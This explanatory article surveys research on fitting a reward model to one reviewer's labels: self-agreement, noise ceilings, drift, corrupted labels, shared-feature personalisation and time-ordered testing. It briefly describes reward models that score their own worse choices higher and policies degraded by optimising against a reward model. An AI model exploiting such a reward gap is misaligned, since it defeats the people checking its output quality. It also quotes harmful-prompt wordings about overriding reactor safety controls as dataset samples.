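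The editor's random slips also affect training, but they tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. In a test, even a model that has learned her taste perfectly loses a point every time she slips. The reward model in the earlier example agreed with her on 78% of new drafts. A team needs to know her self-agreement, which is how often she gives the same label when shown the same item again, to tell whether that is poor or close to the best possible.

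### Ten people, three days apart

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of when people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, includes a small test of self-agreement. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history and compared two responses to each, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

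Reviewers preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). When their original preference was slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), not much better than a coin toss. When they had called one response much better, they chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). A move to "about the same" counts as a disagreement here, so some people may have stopped preferring either response rather than switched to the other one. Near-identical responses probably don't explain the disagreements, because the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

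The test is too small to give precise figures. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%. The real uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. A team with a single reviewer would also want to know whether some of the ten were much more consistent than others, but seven or eight comparisons per person are too few to show that.

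The researchers then tested their reward model only on strong preferences, and it predicted 72.8% of them correctly. This is very close to the 73.9% self-agreement rate, but the model could still have had room to improve, because it was predicting the preferences of people whose labels it had not trained on, and self-agreement is not the same as the noise ceiling.

### From self-agreement to the noise ceiling

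Suppose there are two possible labels, and the editor has a settled preference on every item. Each time she labels an item, she slips and gives the wrong label with probability $e$, independently of what she did before. Her two labels agree if she slips both times or neither time, so her self-agreement $A$ is:

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If her self-agreement $A$ is 0.68, her slip rate $e$ is 0.2. A perfect model always predicts her settled preference, so it matches her new label whenever she doesn't slip, which is 80% of the time. This ceiling is higher than her self-agreement, so a model can predict her new labels better than her own earlier labels do, because her earlier labels also contain slips.

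Now suppose instead that she never slips on a share $s$ of the items and tosses a coin on the rest. Her self-agreement is then:

$$A = s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

With $A$ at 0.68, $s$ is 0.36. A perfect model gets that 36% of items right, plus half of the other 64%, for a total of 68%. In this case the ceiling equals her self-agreement.

Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between, steadier on some items than on others. Give each item its own steadiness $d$, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for an item she always labels the same way, so that she gives the more likely label with probability $(1+d)/2$. Averaged over all items:

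$$A = \frac{1 + \overline{d^2}}{2}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \frac{1 + \overline{d}}{2}$$

A self-agreement of 68% means that the average of $d^2$ is 0.36. The average of $d$ is then at most 0.6, when all items are equally steady, and at least 0.36, when every item is either fixed or a coin toss. So the true ceiling lies between 68% and 80%. The same calculation gives a range for each group in the repeat test:

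| Original preference | Self-agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 58.6% | 59% | 71% |
| Strong | 73.9% | 74% | 85% |
| All | 68.0% | 68% | 80% |

Allowing for sampling error in the 68% widens the overall range to roughly 57% to 88%, which is too wide to help much in judging a particular model. With three labels, such as approve, edit and reject, the ceiling is between $A$ and $\sqrt{A}$ by a similar argument.

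The editor could get a better estimate from her own log. Suppose she reviews 100 old drafts again and makes the same decision, to approve or not, on 82 of them. The ceiling for a reward model is then between 82% and 90%, and the one that matched 78% of her decisions is 4 to 12 points below it. With 100 repeats, the margin of error on her self-agreement is about 8 points either way. With 20 repeats it would be about 17 points, so 20 would be enough to detect a reviewer who answers at random but not to judge a decent model.

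All of this assumes that her two labels are independent and that her standards stay the same between them. Neuroscientists make a similar assumption when they estimate how well a model could predict brain activity. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains that the usual methods treat each repeated recording as a fixed signal plus independent noise.

Drift breaks this assumption. In an extreme case, the editor is perfectly consistent on any given day but changes her mind about 32% of the drafts over three days. Her self-agreement is again 68%, and the formulas again give a ceiling of 68% to 80%. But a model trained on today's standards could predict today's decisions perfectly, while a model trained on her standards from three days ago would get only 68% of them right. Drift can therefore make the estimated ceiling too low for decisions made now and too high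 for decisions made later.

When a reviewer sees a draft again soon, her standards have had less time to change, but she is more likely to remember her first answer and repeat it, which makes her look more consistent than she is. A team could show her some drafts again after a few days and others after a few months. If she agrees with her first answers much less often after the longer gap, her standards have probably changed, though fading memory could explain part of the difference.

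### Repeat labels in other research

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on four labelling tasks and found that people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time when shown the same item again. They also reviewed work in natural language processing and found that few papers report self-agreement.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger retest, from survey research. In it, 1,052 American adults answered the same questions about their attitudes twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The best language model in the study predicted 75.2% of their answers. That is about four points below the retest rate, but the square-root rule allows a ceiling of up to 89%, so the model may have been as much as 14 points below the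 best possible score.

Some judgments seem steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were, and their ratings were highly stable when a pair came back much later with the order reversed. Different raters agreed only weakly on similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33). This is encouraging for a model of one reviewer, because a person can be consistent in a judgment that others don't share. But judging how similar two texts are is a narrower task than judging which is better.

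*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) followed a single expert, which is closer to the editor's situation. The expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". They did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions, even though the expert had invented the labelling scheme.

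The changes also followed a pattern that independent slips wouldn't produce. In two of the myths, the expert started the same function one step earlier or later about twice as often as chance would predict. This is one person's reading of Sumerian myths, which is very different from approving emails, and the expert's judgement could have drifted over the gaps of several months. Still, the editor might notice the same weak paragraph every time she reads a draft but waver between fixing it and rejecting the draft.

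### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. One is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. People chose their own topics and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The other is PluriHarms, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

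Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The typical person's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

These figures are a poor measure of self-agreement. In PRISM, people see up to four models' answers to the same opening message, so two entries with the same prompt can contain different answers, which a consistent person could score differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 contained the same answer, and only 44 contained the same answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues selected those 44 because the scores differed, so those pairs don't show how often people contradict themselves.

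In one of the 44 cases, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. In another, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as cases where the person probably had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. However, people may have given some of these repeat ratings at the same time. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers sampled from the same model, and answers as short as a greeting can easily be identical. Someone who sees two identical answers side by side may feel obliged to rate one higher.

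The PluriHarms comparison uses seven pairs of similar prompts, not exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of the pairs differed in how harmful they were, so a reviewer could be right to score them 15 points apart. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

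Two wordings treated as equivalent may not mean the same thing. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first wording also scored 15 points higher on average across everyone, so many people may have seen a real difference in meaning.

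In the paper's most quoted result, filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure, which compares how much a person's scores vary among prompts on the same theme with how much they vary within random groups of prompts that the person rated. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 therefore looks consistent, while someone who scores a worried parent's question differently from a dangerous request looks inconsistent. The "consistent" half of the raters also gave scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, but their measure may simply favour people who judge by topic.

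The 18.6% figure also looks too high. In simulated panels of five raters, the majority verdict changed for 17 of 150 prompts (11%) when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 prompts when all five came from the less consistent half. It takes both groups together to reach nearly 19%, so the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters is probably closer to 11%. A team with one reviewer can't filter out people, but it could give less weight to the kinds of item on which she contradicts herself.

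### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. They then had to explain their choice for ten of the pairs. For four of those ten, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. They did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Psychologists call this choice blindness and had earlier found it with photographs of faces.

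The 91% figure makes people's choices look less meaningful than they were. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation matched the response the person had chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. People clearly defended the swapped response in only 42 cases, and another 71 explanations were too vague to match to either response. The page never showed both responses together, and some people may have noticed the swap but not reported it. The experiment also didn't ask anyone to choose again, so it didn't directly measure self-agreement. It does suggest that if the editor picks a reason for each rejection, she should do so immediately, because an explanation she gives a week later may be invented.

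Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in a large public dataset of comparisons before training. Wu measured signal as the average difference between the model's scores for the preferred and the rejected response. For a model with 86 million parameters, the signal halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. For one with 2 billion, it halved at 32.6%. The 20% slip rate calculated earlier falls between these two rates. Pairwise accuracy changed little, falling for the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

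Wu sees this as a warning that the standard metric misses the damage. That is partly right, but a well-behaved model should also produce a smaller score difference when its labels are noisy. If it would assign a preference a 95% probability with clean labels, it should assign about 80% when 16.3% of the labels are random mistakes. In the Bradley-Terry model, this cuts the score difference from 2.9 to 1.4 without changing which response scores higher.

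When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the choices got worse as corruption increased, and with half the labels reversed they were no better than random. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of responses, so a team watching only those scores would have missed the problem.

Where the wrong labels fall matters even more. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the signal was almost destroyed, but reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Reviewers are likely to waver on close calls, but this should do much less damage than Wu's reversals. Wu reversed all the close calls, which teaches the model the opposite of what people preferred, while a reviewer who can't decide gets only about half of them wrong.

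### Noise around a preference, or no preference?

A reviewer may contradict herself because she has a real preference but sometimes misses it, for instance when she is tired or reading too fast. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model careless annotators as choosing some of their labels by coin toss. If the editor did this on a random 40% of her labels, half of those would be wrong by chance, which gives the 20% slip rate. If she then labelled each item three times, the majority label would match her real preference about 90% of the time, up from 80% for a single label.

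The editor may also have no preference on some items until someone asks. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The psychologist Paul Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. If the editor does this, more labels on the same draft would give a better estimate of how often she gives each answer, but they wouldn't reveal an underlying preference.

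These explanations are hard to tell apart by repeating labels. If she agrees with herself 68% of the time, two labels per item fit both explanations equally well. A third label doesn't help, because under either explanation she would give the same label all three times on 52% of items. With five labels per item, all five would match on 33% of items if her disagreements come from slips and on 40% if they come from coin tosses. A team would need her to label hundreds of items five times each to see that difference reliably.

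The evidence points to a mixture that depends on the item. People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones, as expected if close calls are the least settled. But they also failed to repeat a quarter of their strong preferences, which is hard to explain by indifference. The approve-or-reject formula from the previous section also implies this mixture. A draft exactly at the editor's threshold has a 50% chance of getting the same decision twice. The chance is 61% one point above the threshold and 91% three points above it. If her log contains mostly clearly good and clearly bad drafts, she will be consistent on most of it. For the drafts in between, the model should predict a probability near 50%, whichever explanation is true.

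The distinction matters more when her wavering depends on something in the model's input. Suppose she has no view on a borderline draft but tends to approve it if it opens warmly. The reward model will learn that she likes warm openings, and the policy will produce more of them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue for this reason that a better statistical model of noise would not be enough. They accept that someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference worth learning, but object that the same rate can come from wording or the order of the options, which the model should ignore.

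A good reward model can rule out one explanation for the editor's inconsistency. If she agrees with herself on 82% of repeated drafts and the model correctly predicts 86% of her new decisions on similar drafts, her inconsistency can't all come from drafts she is equally likely to approve or reject. If it did, no model could predict more than 82% of her decisions except by luck.

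## How many labels from one person does the model need?

The number depends mostly on what the model has learned from other people before training on the editor's labels. A model that learns everything from her log probably needs hundreds of labels at least. Ten or twenty may be enough if the model only has to learn how she differs from other people, but nearly all the evidence for such small numbers comes from simulated users.

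### Before the first label

A general reward model can already predict some of a person's preferences without any labels from that person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered those points and one that avoided them. Reward models then had to pick the first kind of answer, with no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash itself did best, choosing correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. Most of the others scored between 60% and 75%, and guessing would score 50%.

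Ma and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between personal preferences and common sense. For example, one user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, and most people in that position would want the same. A model that has learned what people generally find helpful gets such cases right without knowing anything about the individual.

The benchmark's data suggests that quality and style also helped a little. Human annotators rated the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for general helpfulness, and the chosen ones 4.9 or more. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time. That is well above guessing, although Ma and colleagues present it as evidence that style doesn't reveal the right answer. Their better evidence is that paraphrasing every answer changed the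 reward models' accuracy by about two points at most.

When Gemini 3 Flash was also given the list of points, it chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. It had written the answers from those same lists, so this shows that the pairs are consistent, but a reward model for a real person is unlikely to be that accurate.

The starting point is lower with real ratings. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a pooled model on comparisons from 1,113 participants in PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot conversations from the previous section. The model ordered 64% of pairs correctly for 278 other participants. The editor's labels therefore have to improve on a pairwise accuracy of roughly 60% to 75%, and a model trained only on her labels could easily do worse than a pooled model trained without them.

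### Training on one person alone

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate reward model for each user as a baseline. With 5 to 40 answers per user, the best version kept the underlying language model fixed and trained only its final layer, but it still performed poorly. Training the whole model worked better with 100 or more answers. To reach full performance, it needed more than 500 comparisons per user, about 25 times as many as the paper's proposed method.

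Those users were simulated by GPT-4o, which in one dataset was told to prefer two traits, such as concision and formality. A real editor has more complicated preferences and contradicts herself. With the 20% slip rate from the previous section, the measured difference between drafts she likes and drafts she dislikes shrinks to 60% of its true size, because she rejects some drafts she likes and approves some she dislikes. Estimating this smaller difference equally well takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. By this rough calculation, 500 comparisons from a perfectly consistent user correspond to about 1,400 from the editor.

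Training a reward model from scratch on her log seems unlikely to work well, because only the 250 edits are direct comparisons, but it might work if her taste is simple.

### Shared features, personal weights

Shenfeld and colleagues call their own method PReF. It assumes that people judge responses on a small number of shared qualities and differ in how much they care about each. The score is then a weighted sum:

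$$r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot \phi(x,y) = w_{i1}\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{iJ}\phi_J(x,y)$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network that gives each response $J$ numbers, called features, which are the same for everyone. The weights $w_i$ belong to person $i$. Suppose there are three features, for brevity, warmth and formality, and two drafts answer the same email:

| | Brevity | Warmth | Formality | Editor's score | Colleague's score |
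|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Draft B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Editor's weights | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | | |
| Colleague's weights | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | |

The editor and her colleague use the same features, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives the editor an 88% chance of preferring draft A and her colleague a 12% chance.

PReF learns the features from data, so nobody has to name them in advance. It starts from a large table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. Each filled cell records which response the person preferred. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, finds a few patterns that explain most of the table. These patterns give starting values for each person's weights and each pair's features. The network then learns to compute the features from the text, and further training adjusts the network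 and the weights together to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The solution isn't unique, because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the scores unchanged. The training therefore includes a penalty on large weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed either the penalty or the starting values, results varied much more from run to run.

For a new person, $\phi$ stays fixed and only the weights have to be learned, which can be done with logistic regression. Each comparison is one example, with the differences between the two responses' features as inputs and the person's choice as the output. The regression has a single best solution that a computer finds quickly. So few answers are enough because six features require only six weights, whereas the reward model in these experiments has half a billion parameters. With 40 answers per person, adding more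 than about six features brought little further benefit.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC-ROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With fewer than ten answers from a new simulated user, PReF beat the pooled model by 10% to 15%. PReF also selected each question by finding a pair whose answer was most uncertain under the current weights. Fifteen questions selected this way gave better accuracy than 40 random ones. From the emails that arrive, a team can likewise choose which drafts the editor reviews first. Drafts chosen this way aren't typical, so the team should also keep a random sample for measuring accuracy and setting the editor's threshold.

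Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues independently developed the same architecture in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) and tested it on 500 simulated users whose preferences were not used in training. Each user liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model had to learn its own features from other users' choices, without access to these properties. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's preferences. It adapted well with 30 comparisons, and more improved it only slightly.

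Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights to the internal features of an ordinary reward model, trained on the same data but without a record of who gave each label. This did no better than using that model without personal weights. A model trained on everyone's pooled labels can fail to learn a quality that half the people like and half dislike, because their labels cancel out. Learning useful features therefore seems to require data that records which labels came from the same person.

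There is less evidence from real people. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 comparisons to set their weights, then 15 more between a standard GPT-4o answer and a version revised to suit them. They preferred the revised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some volunteers chose it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

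It's encouraging that features from simulated users carried over to real people at all. But the experiment doesn't show that the personal weights were responsible, because everyone might have liked the revised answers better. A good control would have been to show each volunteer some answers revised to suit someone else.

### Correcting a pooled model for one person

A team can also leave the pooled model as it is and adjust its scores for each person. Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, and others rarely go above 60. Raj fits a straight line for each person that converts the pooled score $r$ into a predicted rating:

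$$\text{rating} = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j$$

The offset $\beta_j$ captures how generous person $j$ is, and the slope $\alpha_j$ captures how strongly their ratings respond to the pooled score. With only a few ratings, the fitted line mostly reflects chance, so Raj pulls each person's numbers towards the population average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The weight given to the person's own estimate is:

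$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

Here $\tau^2$ measures how much people really differ, and $V$ measures how uncertain the estimate for this person is. In PRISM, $\tau^2$ for the offset is 115.7, so people's offsets typically differ from the average by about 11 points on the 100-point scale. Individual ratings miss the pooled prediction by about 23.5 points, which makes $V$ roughly 23.5² divided by the number of ratings. Suppose a strict reviewer's ratings so far have averaged 20 points below the prediction:

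| Ratings from this person | Weight on their own estimate | Correction applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3 points down |
| 5 | 0.51 | 10 points down |
| 20 | 0.81 | 16 points down |
| 100 | 0.95 | 19 points down |

Raj tested this on real ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants, each with at least six. Replacing one line for everyone with shrunken personal lines reduced the root-mean-square error from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%. Shrunken lines predicted better than the single line once a person had given five ratings, but made predictions worse at around three. Personal lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the single line. The improvement from shrunken lines fell to 5.88% when Raj held out whole conversations, which is a fairer test because ratings within a conversation tend to be alike. About 28% of people got worse predictions than with the single line.

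Most of the improvement came from correcting the offset, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. This kind of gain appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores. The method mainly learns how generous each person is. Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.3%, because a correction with a positive slope leaves the ranking unchanged.

This means the method can't help pick the best of ten drafts, but it is quite useful for predicting approvals, because the offset acts as the editor's decision threshold. If she approves about 60% of drafts, 50 decisions can at best estimate her threshold with a standard error of about 0.3 points in the approve-or-reject formula. For a borderline draft, that makes the chance of approval uncertain by about 7 percentage points.

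However, Raj's version doesn't yet suit her labels. On a dataset with five-point preferences instead of continuous ratings, Raj's formula predicted a gain of 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Approve, edit and reject are also ordered categories, so a team would do better to apply the same shrinkage to the ordered model's two thresholds.

### Past labels in the prompt or in the weights

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to put the person's earlier choices in its prompt. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten examples from each simulated user, and neither model did better than chance. This is weak evidence about current models, because those two date from 2024 and had to infer odd preferences, such as a liking for adverbs, from only ten examples.

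In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters to use such examples, and found a more basic problem. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite taste, the models kept 86% of their originally correct predictions. The models did use the examples, since including them raised accuracy on the training data from about 50% to 97% or more on one benchmark. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising a user by the questions they had asked.

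Their alternative is called test-time training, which means making small changes to a model's weights while it is in use. For each past comparison, the model computes a list of numbers $k^+$ that summarises the chosen response and another list $k^-$ for the rejected one. A simple formula then changes one part of the network so that responses resembling the chosen ones score higher. In the simplest case, with one such part, the score of a new response with summary $k$ changes by:

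$$\Delta r = c \sum_i \left(k_i^+ - k_i^-\right) \cdot k$$

The constant $c$ sets the size of the change. Reversing all the labels reverses the change exactly. In the experiments, this reversal altered 78% of the originally correct predictions. The update needs no separate training for each person, and scoring was 6 to 10 times as fast as with ordinary per-user fine-tuning.

On three benchmarks of simulated users, this method correctly predicted 61% to 75% of preferences, compared with 51% to 60% for putting examples in the prompt and 49% to 58% for a pooled model. The next best method, which fine-tunes a few weights per user from a starting point chosen to make adaptation easy, predicted 57% to 71%. The formula adds the chosen texts and subtracts the rejected ones, so it could in principle use the editor's unpaired approvals and rejections, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on pairs.

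### How far to trust simulated users

Only two of the experiments on adapting to individuals used labels from real people:

| Method | Who gave the labels | Labels per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per person (Shenfeld and colleagues) | GPT-4o playing users | Over 500 comparisons | Full performance |
| Shared features (Shenfeld and colleagues) | GPT-4o playing users | Under 10 comparisons | AUC-ROC 10% to 15% above the pooled model |
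| Shared features (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 28 real volunteers | 15 comparisons | Preferred to standard GPT-4o answers 67% of the time |
| Shared features (Barreto and colleagues) | Formulas based on 13 text properties | 10 comparisons | About 70% accuracy |
| Shared features (Barreto and colleagues) | Other reward models | 50 comparisons | Equal to or better than the pooled model in most cases |
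| Personal correction (Raj) | 1,394 real PRISM participants | 6 or more ratings | Error 8.58% lower, ranking unchanged |
| Test-time training (Wang and colleagues) | Simulated users, some of them combinations of reward models | A few comparisons | 61% to 75% accuracy |

Shenfeld and colleagues also report results on PRISM, but those labels are simulated too. PReF requires different people to judge the same pairs, and PRISM participants didn't, because they chose their own topics. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o label pairs in the role of each participant, using the descriptions participants had written of themselves.

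Simulated users can make a method look better than it is because their preferences often have the form the method assumes. Barreto and colleagues' simulated users computed a weighted sum of 13 properties, and the model being tested also computes a weighted sum. A real editor has rules that don't fit a weighted sum. She may like short emails unless the news is bad, or reject anything that promises money, however well written. Simulated users are also much more consistent than people, especially when a formula determines their choices.

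Simulating users with other reward models raises a further problem, because these models tend to agree with each other. In the leave-one-out test, Barreto and colleagues learned features from all but one of a group of reward models and then adapted to the remaining one. To get enough disagreement, they kept only the examples on which at least three models differed from the majority. This makes personalisation look more important than it would be on ordinary examples. They expect their method to have a larger advantage with real people, because each reward model averages over many people and so hides some of their differences. They may be right that real people disagree more, but this doesn't account for people being inconsistent or making exceptions.

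The pooled model's score also depends on the benchmark. It scored about 50% on two of Wang and colleagues' three benchmarks, compared with 64% in Raj's test on people it hadn't seen. A method can therefore gain 25 points over a baseline with no useful information and still gain only a few points with real reviewers.

Language models' judgements also match each other more closely than they match people's. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three people and five language models which facts about a user should influence the answer to a given prompt. Agreement was higher among the models (kappa of 0.60) than among the people (0.43), and was only 0.30 between models and people. The models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, and the people about 20%. When language models wrote personalised answers, the people judged 55% of them no better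 than generic ones, while language-model judges gave them higher ratings. If one language model plays the user and another judges the result, a method can score well with answers that language models rate highly and people don't.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on these human judgements of personalised answers. There were about 1,100 judgements in total, roughly as many as in the editor's log, and the models' scores correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.3. The editor's log may be easier to learn from, because the annotators were judging on behalf of other users, which is harder than judging for oneself. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect much from a thousand human labels.

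### What a team with one reviewer can borrow

The editor's company can't learn shared features from her log, because one person's labels don't show how people differ. The easiest alternative is to use a pretrained general reward model. The team scores her drafts with it, then uses her decisions to fit two or three numbers, namely the thresholds and perhaps a slope. A few dozen labels should be enough for a reasonable fit. If the model's scores rank emails differently than she would, adding more of her labels won't correct the ranking.

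To change the ranking, the team needs features, which it could learn from a public dataset that records who gave each label. It could then fit the reviewer's weights on her own log. Barreto and colleagues' training method requires only anonymous rater identifiers, so PRISM would work, although PReF would also require several people to judge the same pairs. But PRISM consists of conversations with chatbots, so it can probably supply features for length, tone and directness, but not for whether an email to a freelance writer mentions the fee. No choice of weights can represent a preference about something for which $\phi$ has no feature.

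The team could instead have a language model play a few dozen imaginary editors with different tastes and compare pairs of the company's own draft emails. The team would then learn $\phi$ from those comparisons and the real editor's weights from her own decisions. Shenfeld and colleagues' results with volunteers provide some support for this, since the features used there also came entirely from simulated users. The weaknesses of simulated users matter less here, because the real editor supplies the weights and the test data. The team can also add features by hand, such as whether a draft contains a date.

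None of these experiments measured how accuracy grows with the number of approvals, edits and rejections from one real person, so the team should measure it. It can set aside 200 of the editor's decisions for testing and train on 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 of the rest. At each size, it can compare the general model with her thresholds, the shared features with her weights, and a model trained only on her decisions. With 200 test decisions, the margin of error on each accuracy is about 6 points, though comparisons between models on the same drafts are usually more precise. If accuracy barely rises between 400 and 800 labels and is still well below her noise ceiling, the model is probably missing information that more labels won't provide, such as her calendar.

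## How well does the model predict the same reviewer's later decisions?

If a team picks its 200 test decisions at random from the editor's log, the measured accuracy will probably be too high. Random test drafts come from the same weeks as the training drafts, so the model has already learned from decisions the editor made just before and after each one, sometimes in the same email thread. Once the model is in use, every draft it scores is newer than all of its training data. It would be fairer to train on the earlier decisions and test on the later ones.

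Suppose the editor made her 1,000 decisions over five months, 200 a month, and at the start of the fifth month adopted a rule that reverses her decision on 15% of drafts. The model would otherwise be right 80% of the time, and the rule affects only drafts it used to get right. The model keeps predicting the old decision on these drafts because her log contains four months of old decisions and one month of new ones. A random test set of 200 drafts includes about 40 from the fifth month. The rule affects six of them, so measured accuracy drops only to 77%. In the sixth month the rule affects 30 of 200 drafts, and accuracy is 65%. If the team had trained on the first four months and tested on the fifth, it would have measured 65% before the sixth month began.

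A single date-ordered split measures accuracy for only one month. To see how quickly accuracy falls, the team can train on one month and test on each later month, then repeat this from other starting months. Each training set should have the same number of labels, because extra labels alone may improve accuracy.

### Standards, tasks and outputs

Each entry in the log has a request $x$, a draft $y$ and a decision $d$. The probability of seeing a particular entry is a product of three parts:

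$$p(x, y, d) = p(x)\; p(y \mid x)\; p(d \mid x, y)$$

The first part describes which requests arrive, the second how the assistant answers them, and the third how the editor judges the answers. Any of the three can change from month to month.

If a writer misreads "Friday" and misses the issue's deadline, the reviewer might change her standards and stop approving emails that give a deadline without a date. The log would still contain dozens of such emails marked as approved, but those labels would no longer correctly predict her decisions.

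The tasks change if the magazine starts organising a festival and the inbox fills with questions from sponsors. She judges emails exactly as before, so the reward model's old labels are all still correct, but none of them are for emails about sponsorship.

The assistant's outputs change if the company moves it to a newer language model. The old assistant was sometimes rude, and the reward model learned to spot rudeness because that explained many of the reviewer's rejections. The new assistant is always polite but sometimes promises things the magazine can't deliver. A reward model that mostly checks for politeness will approve nearly everything. Training the assistant against the reward model also changes the assistant's outputs, often for the worse.

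One of these changes can cause another. For example, the editor might become stricter because the assistant has improved, as Knox and Stone suspected of their trainers. Her inconsistency on identical drafts also causes errors, but it won't necessarily get worse over time.

### Votes and ratings with dates

A search found no study that trained a reward model on one reviewer's earlier approvals, rejections and edits and tested it on the same person's later ones. *Scholar Inbox* (Flicke, Angrabeit and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match in the type of label. It describes a website that recommends scientific papers. The site trains a separate classifier for each researcher on that person's upvotes and downvotes, plus 5,000 random papers that count as mild negatives. Users have 78 upvotes on average. The best version distinguished upvoted from downvoted papers with a balanced accuracy of 78.3%.

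This is encouraging for models of one real person, although it is probably easier to predict whether a paper is on someone's topic than whether an email is good enough to send. The main results don't separate votes by date, so they don't show how quickly a researcher's classifier loses accuracy. Flicke and colleagues have released 800,000 ratings from more than 14,000 users, and if these include dates, someone could measure this fairly easily.

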